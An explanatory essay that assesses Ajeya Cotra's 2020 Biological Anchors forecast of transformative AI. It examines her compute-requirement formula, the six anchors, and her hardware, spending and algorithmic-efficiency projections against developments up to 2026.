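# The 2020 Biological Anchors Forecast of Transformative AI as a Test of AI Risk Forecasting

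## What the report predicted and why it mattered

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It estimates when an AI developer would first be able to afford to train an AI that transforms the world economy. Cotra's median date was about 2050, meaning she thought there was an even chance of this happening by then. She estimated how much computation the training would take by starting from biological quantities, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

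Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because it funded work on the risks of advanced AI, and how best to spend that money depends on whether the danger is fifteen years away or sixty. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that testing this claim was loosely a focus of the project. This is why her results give such prominence to 2036, the end of Karnofsky's twenty-year period.

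Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, as she recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). OpenAI had released GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, three months before she began, and it released the much larger GPT-3 a month before she finished. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a finished model, is usually measured by the total FLOP it uses.

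GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, was not yet much use. Programmers had begun to try code-completion models, which Cotra thought "already a little bit useful" for routine work. She estimated that GPT-3 was somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, and that the large models of a year or two earlier were closer in size to a honeybee's.

### The method in outline

Ray Kurzweil and others had already used the brain to forecast AI. They estimated its computing power, projected the falling price of computer hardware, and expected human-level AI around the time hardware as powerful as the brain would cost about $1,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that she found this too early, because even with a computer fast enough to run a mind, somebody still has to find the right program, and the search may take vastly more computation than running the program.

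In current AI the search is training. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of the report for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition model hears a recording, guesses the words, receives the right answer and adjusts its internal wiring a little, millions of times over. The bill depends on two things. A bigger model needs more computation for every try, and a longer task makes every try longer: a million attempts at something that takes an hour cost far more than a million attempts at something that takes a second. (Some long tasks break up into short ones. A model that has learned to add one good sentence to a half-written essay can write a whole essay by repeating the trick, and how far the most important tasks break up in this way was, according to Karnofsky, the part of the analysis that technical reviewers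 disputed most.)

Cotra first estimated R, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how much a developer could afford in each later year. This depends on the dollars that the biggest spender would put into a single run (D), the number of operations (FLOP) that a dollar buys (F), and the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed since 2020 (A). Training becomes affordable in the first year that D × F × A, which forecasters call effective compute, reaches R. For example, using invented numbers, a developer with $1 billion can buy 10^27 FLOP at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, that run is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

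Nobody knows R, so Cotra gave it a probability distribution, blended from six anchors. She told Filan that the estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For any given year, the chance that training is affordable is the share of the distribution at or below the effective compute projected for that year. As the affordable amount grows, that share rises from a few percent in the 2020s to most of the way to 100% by 2100.

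Karnofsky estimated that if the model had to be ten times the size of a human brain, and each try at a task took it days or months of intensive thought, training it in 2021 would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast therefore relies on decades of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets to make training affordable.

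### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI, or TAI, means software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Cotra measured that impact by economic growth, with TAI making the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), her colleague Tom Davidson puts her threshold at roughly 20–30% a year. At 30% growth, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

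The world economy has never grown by 30% a year. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. World growth passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would have some precedent, though earlier ones took centuries. Davidson also looked at a survey of economists, all of whom thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The survey had not prompted them to think about AI. He concluded that growth above 30% by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

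Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) present TAI as an alternative to concepts like AGI, to cover AI that may fit none of them but still have extreme and long-lasting effects. Cotra told Filan that TAI was "slightly broader" than AGI. A collection of specialised programs could qualify as TAI, and so could a single model with gaps in its abilities, if either sped up the economy enough.

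TAI is probably an easier target than AGI if AGI means a program that equals people at everything. But most definitions of AGI are looser. They describe what a system can do, often as measured by tests, and a system could meet them while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. Cotra pictured TAI as a virtual worker that could do anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a worker would be transformative, but that something far less capable would not be. In the report, she also thought it likely that AI short of TAI, trained on brief tasks with methods close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service calls, booking appointments, copy-editing and routine programming.

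The definition is also conditional, since it concerns how the software would affect growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. Slow adoption could therefore keep TAI from showing up in the statistics for a while. A year of 30% growth driven by AI would be enough to confirm that TAI had arrived, but a year of 3% growth would not quite rule it out.

### The dates, and what they are dates of

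In 2022, Cotra restated her 2020 forecast as a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Both figures are rounded, and she chose 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. According to a 2022 guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, the calculation itself produced probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, reaching 50% in 2052.

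The calculated percentages are the probability that some project could obtain enough computation to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, provided that prices, budgets and algorithms keep changing in a business-as-usual way. Cotra wrote that her model "is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

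Cotra had to use judgement to turn this calculation into a date for TAI. For near years, such as 2025, she expected it to overestimate the probability of TAI, because a developer that could pay for the computation might still lack the data or be held up by safety testing and regulation. For distant years, such as 2075, she expected it to underestimate the probability, because researchers would probably have found a different and cheaper route by then. TAI might also come early through many specialised systems working together, without a single giant training run. Cotra therefore treated the output as a rough central estimate of when TAI would arrive. She admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more rigorous analysis would have handled one by one. Some of her technical advisers disagreed and treated the probabilities as low-end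 estimates.

The report's median of 2050 combines a calculated date for affordability with a judgement that the errors on either side of it roughly cancel. The advisers' view had a decent argument behind it. Once the brute-force route is affordable, somebody may take it or any cheaper one, so the calculated date is something like a soft upper limit. Karnofsky put the idea into the title of a follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). In his lay summary he wrote that the report seemed to him more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but that he preferred to err on the conservative side because a claim this large carries a burden of proof. By December 2021 his own median was around 2060, later than the report's. Such caution is easy to defend to an audience that finds the subject outlandish, but it only pushes dates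 later, and it did not come from the calculation.

### A draft with a large readership

Cotra attached more warnings to the report than most forecasters do. The report grew out of conversations with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. She asked readers not to attribute her conclusions to them or to the foundation as an institution. The report was a work in progress that she might edit substantially. She released it in September 2020 as a set of Google documents with a spreadsheet and computer code. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), describes the numbers as "very much in flux". In both the report and the announcement, she asked people not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its main graphs on Twitter.

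The report became a standard reference. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander was amused that Open Philanthropy called it informal when it ran to 169 pages and was likely to sway millions of dollars in grants. Epoch AI thought that it had probably influenced many AI safety researchers in a major way, but that few people had read it in full. Epoch AI later averaged five forecasts built on explicit models and gave Cotra's half of the total weight. One reader, commenting under the announcement, called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared it to a proper climate model in a field where others just extended the temperature curve.

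The most important endorsement came from Karnofsky, who called the method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about when TAI was likely to come. He meant that it influenced him more than any other argument he could assess for himself, as distinct from views he held because people he trusted held them. In the lay summary, he called it the best available way of arriving at a best guess, but less trustworthy than climate modelling, on which many experts have worked for decades.

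In 2022, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. Alexander revisited the report in February 2026 and called its premises "impressively correct" and its conclusion "twenty years too late". TAI has not arrived, so the criticism of the conclusion compares 2050 with other people's current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s according to Astral Codex Ten. Still, many readers of the report have also come to praise its reasoning and doubt its date. People who worry about AI risk ask others to act on forecasts like this one years before anyone can check them, and for a time this was the most detailed forecast they had. The report therefore raises the question of how far anyone should trust their forecasting if its reasoning was good and its date was wrong.

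## How much computation a transformative model would need

Cotra spent most of the report on R, the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. For four of her six anchors she used one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in one training example, and K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs.

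F counts operations per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person would in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words of text, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's central estimate of the human brain's computation was 10^15 FLOP per second. She set F ten times higher, at 10^16, to allow for the AI designs of 2020 being cruder than the brain's.

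P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. In the networks of 2020, each parameter took part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network ran. A model working at human speed would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. (Synapses in the brain fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second.) Each parameter would therefore take part in 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. Dividing 10^16 by this range gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

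K and α are scaling constants that describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the model. Cotra drew them from theory and from experiments on much smaller models. Her α is 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples. In a worked example, she uses 1,700 for K. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, K × P^α is about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of H.

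If a training example lasts 32 seconds, the midpoint of Cotra's short range, the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If it lasts a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10^38. The report's medians for these cases are about 10^31 and 10^38, so the hand calculation is about twenty times the median for the short horizon and twice the median for the long one. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions rather than single best guesses, which can shift the median. Epoch AI's guide gives 10^32 for the short case. The twentyfold error is small compared with the gap between the two medians, which is seven orders of magnitude and comes nearly all from H.

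The exponent α is also open to dispute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites theoretical results that could imply an α of 1, and a commenter took the post to mean that α could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 without changing K would multiply the number of examples needed by about 800. But a higher α requires a lower K for the formula to still fit existing models, and lowering K offsets much of the increase.

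### The horizon length

H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at every word, so its H is about a second. If a model ran a company for a year and the only feedback was the annual profit, H would be close to a year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought every value from one second to several years was plausible.

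Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI learns. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft, needed 400,000 years of play, while a professional player trains for a few years. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills on the job about as fast as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand. Training would have to discover one, a process called meta-learning. Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, and it may take about that long to see which of two learners is better. For this reason, she treated a horizon of months or years as the "naive" default.

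She also listed ways around this problem. Human raters can reward a promising step without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of verbal reasoning, combine them into long chains, and then train on the conclusions. Some long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty minutes. Its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

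From 2024, AI companies sold models that reason at length in writing before they answer, which is close to Cotra's idea of chaining short steps. She had expected such tactics to require years of know-how, and thought they were more likely to reduce horizons to minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but her model kept the probabilities fixed. Chaining short steps is one of the main ways to reduce the computation needed for training, so leaving its growing likelihood out of the calculation made the forecast later than her own reasoning implied.

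Real training mixes examples of many lengths, and the average length is very sensitive to the mix. If 1% of examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three days. Cotra also tried a scheme in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%.

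A later paper, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, reports that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, the computation needed still grows as a power of model size, with an exponent similar to the one Cotra used. But the number of samples needed was the sum of two parts, one proportional to the horizon and one independent of it. Cotra's formula multiplies everything by H, so it probably overstates how much computation long horizons add. The experiments did not include rare rewards, which would increase the computation needed.

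### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. The other three anchors are based on a human lifetime, the human genome and evolution.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
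| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | none given | 10% |

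(Epoch AI's guide has the weights of the short and long horizons the other way round.)

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10^27. Her reasons were that existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, that babies may be born with useful knowledge that a model has to learn, and that manufactured things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. The table's 10^28 also includes the efficient-markets cut.

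The genome anchor uses the same formula as the horizon anchors but replaces P with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then built large brains. Cotra was sceptical, partly because mice have genomes of about the same size. If genome size determined the training cost, a mouse-like model that learned new video games as fast as people do should have cost a little over $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one.

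For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation our ancestors have performed since the first neurons evolved, about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that 10^21 of these ancestors were alive at any time and that each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, as a nematode worm does. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the lower anchors according to how plausible she found each, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor. For the remaining 10%, where even the evolution anchor's amount is not enough, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

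According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, Davidson's model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE, used Cotra's method to estimate how much computation training would require. Any error in that method would therefore also affect their forecasts, so they are not fully independent checks on hers.

### The efficient-markets cut

Some of the distributions gave a fair chance to requirements that a company could already have met. Cotra thought that if a training run of AlphaStar's size or a little larger could produce transformative AI, somebody would already have trained it, or at least made a lot of money from something close. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million. She called this the "efficient markets" argument, after the theory that investors rarely leave large, obvious profits unclaimed.

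Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and left probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged. Between those points, she reduced the probability by a percentage that shrank evenly with each factor of ten, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP kept about half its probability. These reductions removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon distribution, and less than 5% of each of the others.

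Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so what Cotra removed from the low requirements went to higher ones, which take longer to afford. The median of the lifetime anchor rose tenfold, from 10^27 to 10^28. She also counted the argument against the lifetime anchor when she set its weight, treating it as almost a factor of two. Most of the effect fell on the 2020s, when the low requirements would have come within reach, and the overall median barely moved. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thought the true requirement much lower, had more to lose from such a cut.)

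The conclusion has held up so far, since no training run in the discounted range has produced transformative AI. The argument for it was weaker, because the fact that nobody has trained a model is fairly weak evidence that training it would be unprofitable. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching it with 2020 algorithms might have taken ten times as much computation, or about $2 billion at the price Cotra used. GPT-4 turned out to be a valuable product, and the largest technology companies had that much money in 2020, but none of them tried to build such a model then.

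### The nematodes

The evolution anchor has attracted more ridicule than any other part of the report, because its 10^41 FLOP is in effect an estimate of how much computation the world's nematodes have done, which seems unrelated to how humans became intelligent. Critics add that because the author kept a number like this, readers should trust the method's other numbers less.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, sits near the average. He wrote that the estimates would barely change if that were the only anchor.

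The median depends little on the evolution anchor. The three anchors below the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35%, as do the two above it together with "none of these". The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though this is approximate because the distributions overlap. Removing the evolution anchor and scaling up the other weights lowers the median slightly but keeps it within the medium-horizon range. An error of a factor of a million in Cotra's worm count for the evolution anchor would not have changed the median, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it the high values are.

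The reply works less well for the rest of the forecast. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 comes largely from the low anchors, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would remove much of it. The probability by 2100 depends on the high anchors. The low and high anchors also cancel because of weights that Cotra chose by judgement rather than measurement. Alexander is therefore right that the worms did not cause the error in the date, but the balance is no evidence that the date was well founded. The medium-horizon anchor needs its own justification, and its weak point is H.

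A more technical objection is that the worm-based estimate is too low. Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that neurons respond to a world, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the world as well. A commenter estimated how much computation that might take. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, the environment could use another 4 × 10^24 without changing the total much. Spread over the surface of the Earth, that is about 10^10 FLOP per simulated second for each square metre, or a good graphics card for every ten-metre square. Nobody knows whether intelligence could evolve in a world simulated at that level of detail.

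In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to pursue Sempere's point but made little progress, so they tried a different check. They estimated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support, and got 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP at that of a whole human body. They regard both as upper limits, since most living things probably process information less efficiently than people do. These figures are close to Cotra's and don't rely on data about worms, but they don't settle how much computation a simulated world would need.

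The evolution anchor makes most sense as a rough upper limit. Cotra gave good reasons to expect that engineers could do better than evolution, which used far larger populations than a search needs and selected animals on a very noisy signal, whether they happened to survive and breed. For example, AlphaStar could do more than the earliest jellyfish, although its entire training used less computation, by her estimate, than one second of evolution.

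### What the training runs since 2020 have shown

Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-3. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, above 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate given in Astral Codex Ten, the largest in late 2026 would use around 10^27 FLOP.

The comparison must also account for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate given in the same post, it grows by a factor of about 700 in six years. The largest training runs of late 2026 would then be equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP in the report's terms, give or take a factor of ten.

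That is past the median of the lifetime anchor and about a tenth of the short-horizon median. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the requirement was almost certainly not 10^24 FLOP, a human lifetime's worth of computation, and probably not 10^28 either. The second conclusion is less certain because the conversion is rough and because existing software might already transform the economy if people used it wherever it was profitable. Requirements above 10^30 FLOP remain untested. Most of Cotra's probability lies there, including more than half of the short-horizon anchor and nearly all of the medium-horizon one, and all those anchors predict that smaller runs would not produce transformative AI.

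The abilities of existing models give only indirect evidence of how much computation a transformative model would need. By early 2026, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI could often complete very large software engineering jobs if the result was easy to check. Redwood's earlier *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought steady progress without any very large jumps. Steady progress would be expected if ability rises smoothly with computation, but it does not show how much more computation is needed.

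One of Cotra's smaller estimates comes closer to being tested. She applied her formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, assuming a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. She got 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the result fits 3 × 10^9.) Training GPT-4 also took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In early 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, recommended watching Anthropic's model Claude play Pokémon. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* says Claude "spends hours wandering through levels that a human could finish in minutes", forgets where it is and gets stuck in loops. Computation on this scale had evidently not been enough by itself. But Claude had learned mostly from text, and Cotra's estimate was for a training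 run devoted to learning new games, so Claude's performance is not a fair test of it.

### Time horizon and effective horizon length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure with a confusingly similar name, the time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

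METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how much experience a training problem requires for each useful piece of feedback. A model can train on next-word prediction, with an effective horizon of about a second, and end up with a time horizon of hours. AI Futures Project uses Cotra's definition to help explain METR's results, and notes in a footnote that its own definition differs somewhat from hers.

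Alexander used METR's results to test Cotra's horizon anchors. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI, so in his view the "seconds" anchor is ruled out. He thought years unlikely too, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. The first inference confuses the length of tasks an AI can do with the time between feedback in training. Cotra's short-horizon anchor holds that training with feedback every few seconds or minutes would be enough if the run were large enough, not that an AI able to do ten-second tasks would transform the economy. Its median estimate of the compute needed is 10^31 FLOP, which the largest runs have probably not reached.

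If anything, METR's results make the short-horizon anchor more plausible. AI Futures Project guesses that about 90% of training is next-word prediction and another 9% is simple coding problems and short essays. If models could learn long tasks only from enormous numbers of long examples, models trained this way should almost always fail at work that takes a person several hours, but they sometimes succeed. A requirement below Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP therefore seems more likely now than it did in 2020.

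This is not strong evidence, for two reasons. Time horizons may have grown faster from 2024 because companies began rewarding models for finishing whole tasks, a kind of training with a longer effective horizon. The tasks are also a poor match for what Cotra had in mind. They are all self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves other people, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes. Cotra expected long horizons because a transformative model would have to keep learning on the job, and a self-contained task of a few hours hardly tests that.

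The measurements are also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the statistics would lower the recent estimates, though the new values would usually stay within those wide intervals. Longer tasks are even harder to measure. A contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argued that most work taking people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained, and that at some point the measure may not be worth keeping in its original form.

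*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's computation for research and development and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. This gives some support to the premise that computation drives ability. Two quantities can grow together without one causing the other, but a divergence between them would have been evidence against Cotra's approach.

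To derive a training requirement from this trend, one would need to know a transformative model's time horizon. METR once suggested a month of working time, 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. AI Futures Project asked its forecasters how long a horizon an AI would need on METR's tasks to match the best human programmers. One gave a range of up to 1,200 years because he was unsure how closely METR's tasks resemble real work.

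## How fast affordable computation would grow

Nobody can yet check most of Cotra's estimate of R, but the other half of her calculation is easier to check because it made predictions for 2025. It required growth rates for computation per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and she did not trust hers much. She thought the hardware forecast was the one in the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because the chip industry publishes detailed forecasts that she had not read. She had spent the least time on algorithms. The hardware forecast has held up well, but the algorithm forecast was badly wrong and accounts for most of the gap between a date near 2050 and a date near 2030.

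### What a dollar buys

At the price Cotra used, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She expected that number to double every two and a half years, or grow by 32% a year. Chips had improved faster than this for decades, through more than one change of technology, but between 2008 and 2018 they improved more slowly. Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in making silicon chips, but she was unwilling to extrapolate the slower trend from ten years of data over a period several times as long. One of her technical advisers also told her that the A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020, was a bigger improvement on its predecessor than the slower trend suggested.

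Moving data accounted for 70–80% of the cost of a graphics chip, so she thought keeping memory closer to the arithmetic might cut total costs to a third. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones might halve the remaining cost. Together these changes would bring a one-time gain, making computation about six times cheaper over five to ten years. Beyond 2040 she was relying on possibilities such as optical computing, and she called that part of the forecast "substantially more murky".

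The measured rate is close to Cotra's forecast, and if her forecast was wrong, it was too slow. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives Epoch AI's estimate as 35–60% a year, and 35% is a doubling every 2.3 years. The 35% figure depends on which years are chosen, and it doesn't fit Epoch AI's headline rates of 2.6-fold growth in spending and 4.6-fold growth in computation, which imply that a dollar bought about 77% more each year.

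Cotra's starting price is harder to judge. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's data as of 2023. Computation was already cheaper than Cotra had expected for 2025, even after she made her 2025 figure several times more optimistic in 2022. But a training run may get much less computation per dollar than chip prices suggest. Outside estimates for training GPT-4.5 are more than 10^26 FLOP and about $400 million, or at least 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The 2020 forecast implied 4 × 10^17 for 2025, so on this evidence it was about right.

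### The billion-dollar training run

Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on the computation for a single training run by 2025, which would require spending to double about every six months. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. She also expected excitement about deep learning to lead several companies to pay for training runs costing a few hundred million dollars before they had earned much revenue from the technology.

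For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from an estimate of what a company could spend in 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A large technology company was worth roughly ten times its cash, and Cotra thought it might borrow 10–50% of its value, or another $100–500 billion, for a project that promised transformative AI. A project costs perhaps two to ten times as much as its final training run, because it also includes staff, data and smaller experiments. She concluded that a company could spend about $100 billion on the final run by 2040.

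Spending would have to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. Cotra described the doubling time as about two years, and the model used 2.5. She capped spending at 1% of the yearly output of the largest national economy. Once spending reached the cap, it would grow with that economy at 3% a year. The cap was cautious by the standard of past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's American output, spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

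Whether the $1 billion forecast came true depends on what counts as the cost. Cotra counts the computation for one training run, in 2020 dollars, and includes unreleased models. In a comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train. If that estimate is right, the forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, or slightly more after inflation. An unpublished run may have cost more. Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unpublished run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's.

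If the definition includes everything a company spends on computation, spending passed the billion-dollar mark early. OpenAI spent $7 billion on computation in 2024, according to the same comment, so a run like GPT-4.5's would be only about 6% of a year's total. Much of the rest paid for experiments, other models and serving customers. Cotra had allowed for some of this in her ratio of project cost to final-run cost, but seventeen to one is well above her range of two to ten, though the comparison is loose.

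Cotra's forecast was only slightly off by her own definition. If costs kept rising about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the first billion-dollar run would have come in early 2026, roughly a year later than she forecast. For a while the forecast looked much less accurate. Cotra had thought it quite likely that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021. In 2022, some of the forecasters Hadshar quotes thought costs had stayed at around $10 million, and the median superforecaster in that tournament expected only $35 million for 2024.

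The forecast for the physical computation used in the largest run was even closer. A billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26. Astral Codex Ten rightly credits Cotra with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. The post also lists the growing length of training runs as something she left out, but her definition of cost covers this at least in part, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much.

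Her mistake about spending was to predict that its growth would slow suddenly after 2025, from a doubling every six months to one every two years or more. The trend going into 2025 was a doubling about every nine months, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports that OpenAI projected its computation would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028.

### Better algorithms

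Cotra's main source on how quickly algorithms improve was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The newest of the six, EfficientNet B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

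With hardware held fixed, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Paul Christiano, who knew the results. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than these rates. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Progress would have to come from work on other problems. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total training computation fell by half. She settled on halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She thought progress should be slower for the low anchors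 because, if one is right, training already takes little computation and there is less waste left to remove. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

Those readers would have done better. With a halving time of two to three and a half years, algorithms become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months makes them 1.7 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI later estimated about three times for language models. Hernandez and Brown's rate was therefore already too slow, and the adjustment slowed it further. With a three-year halving time, the adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

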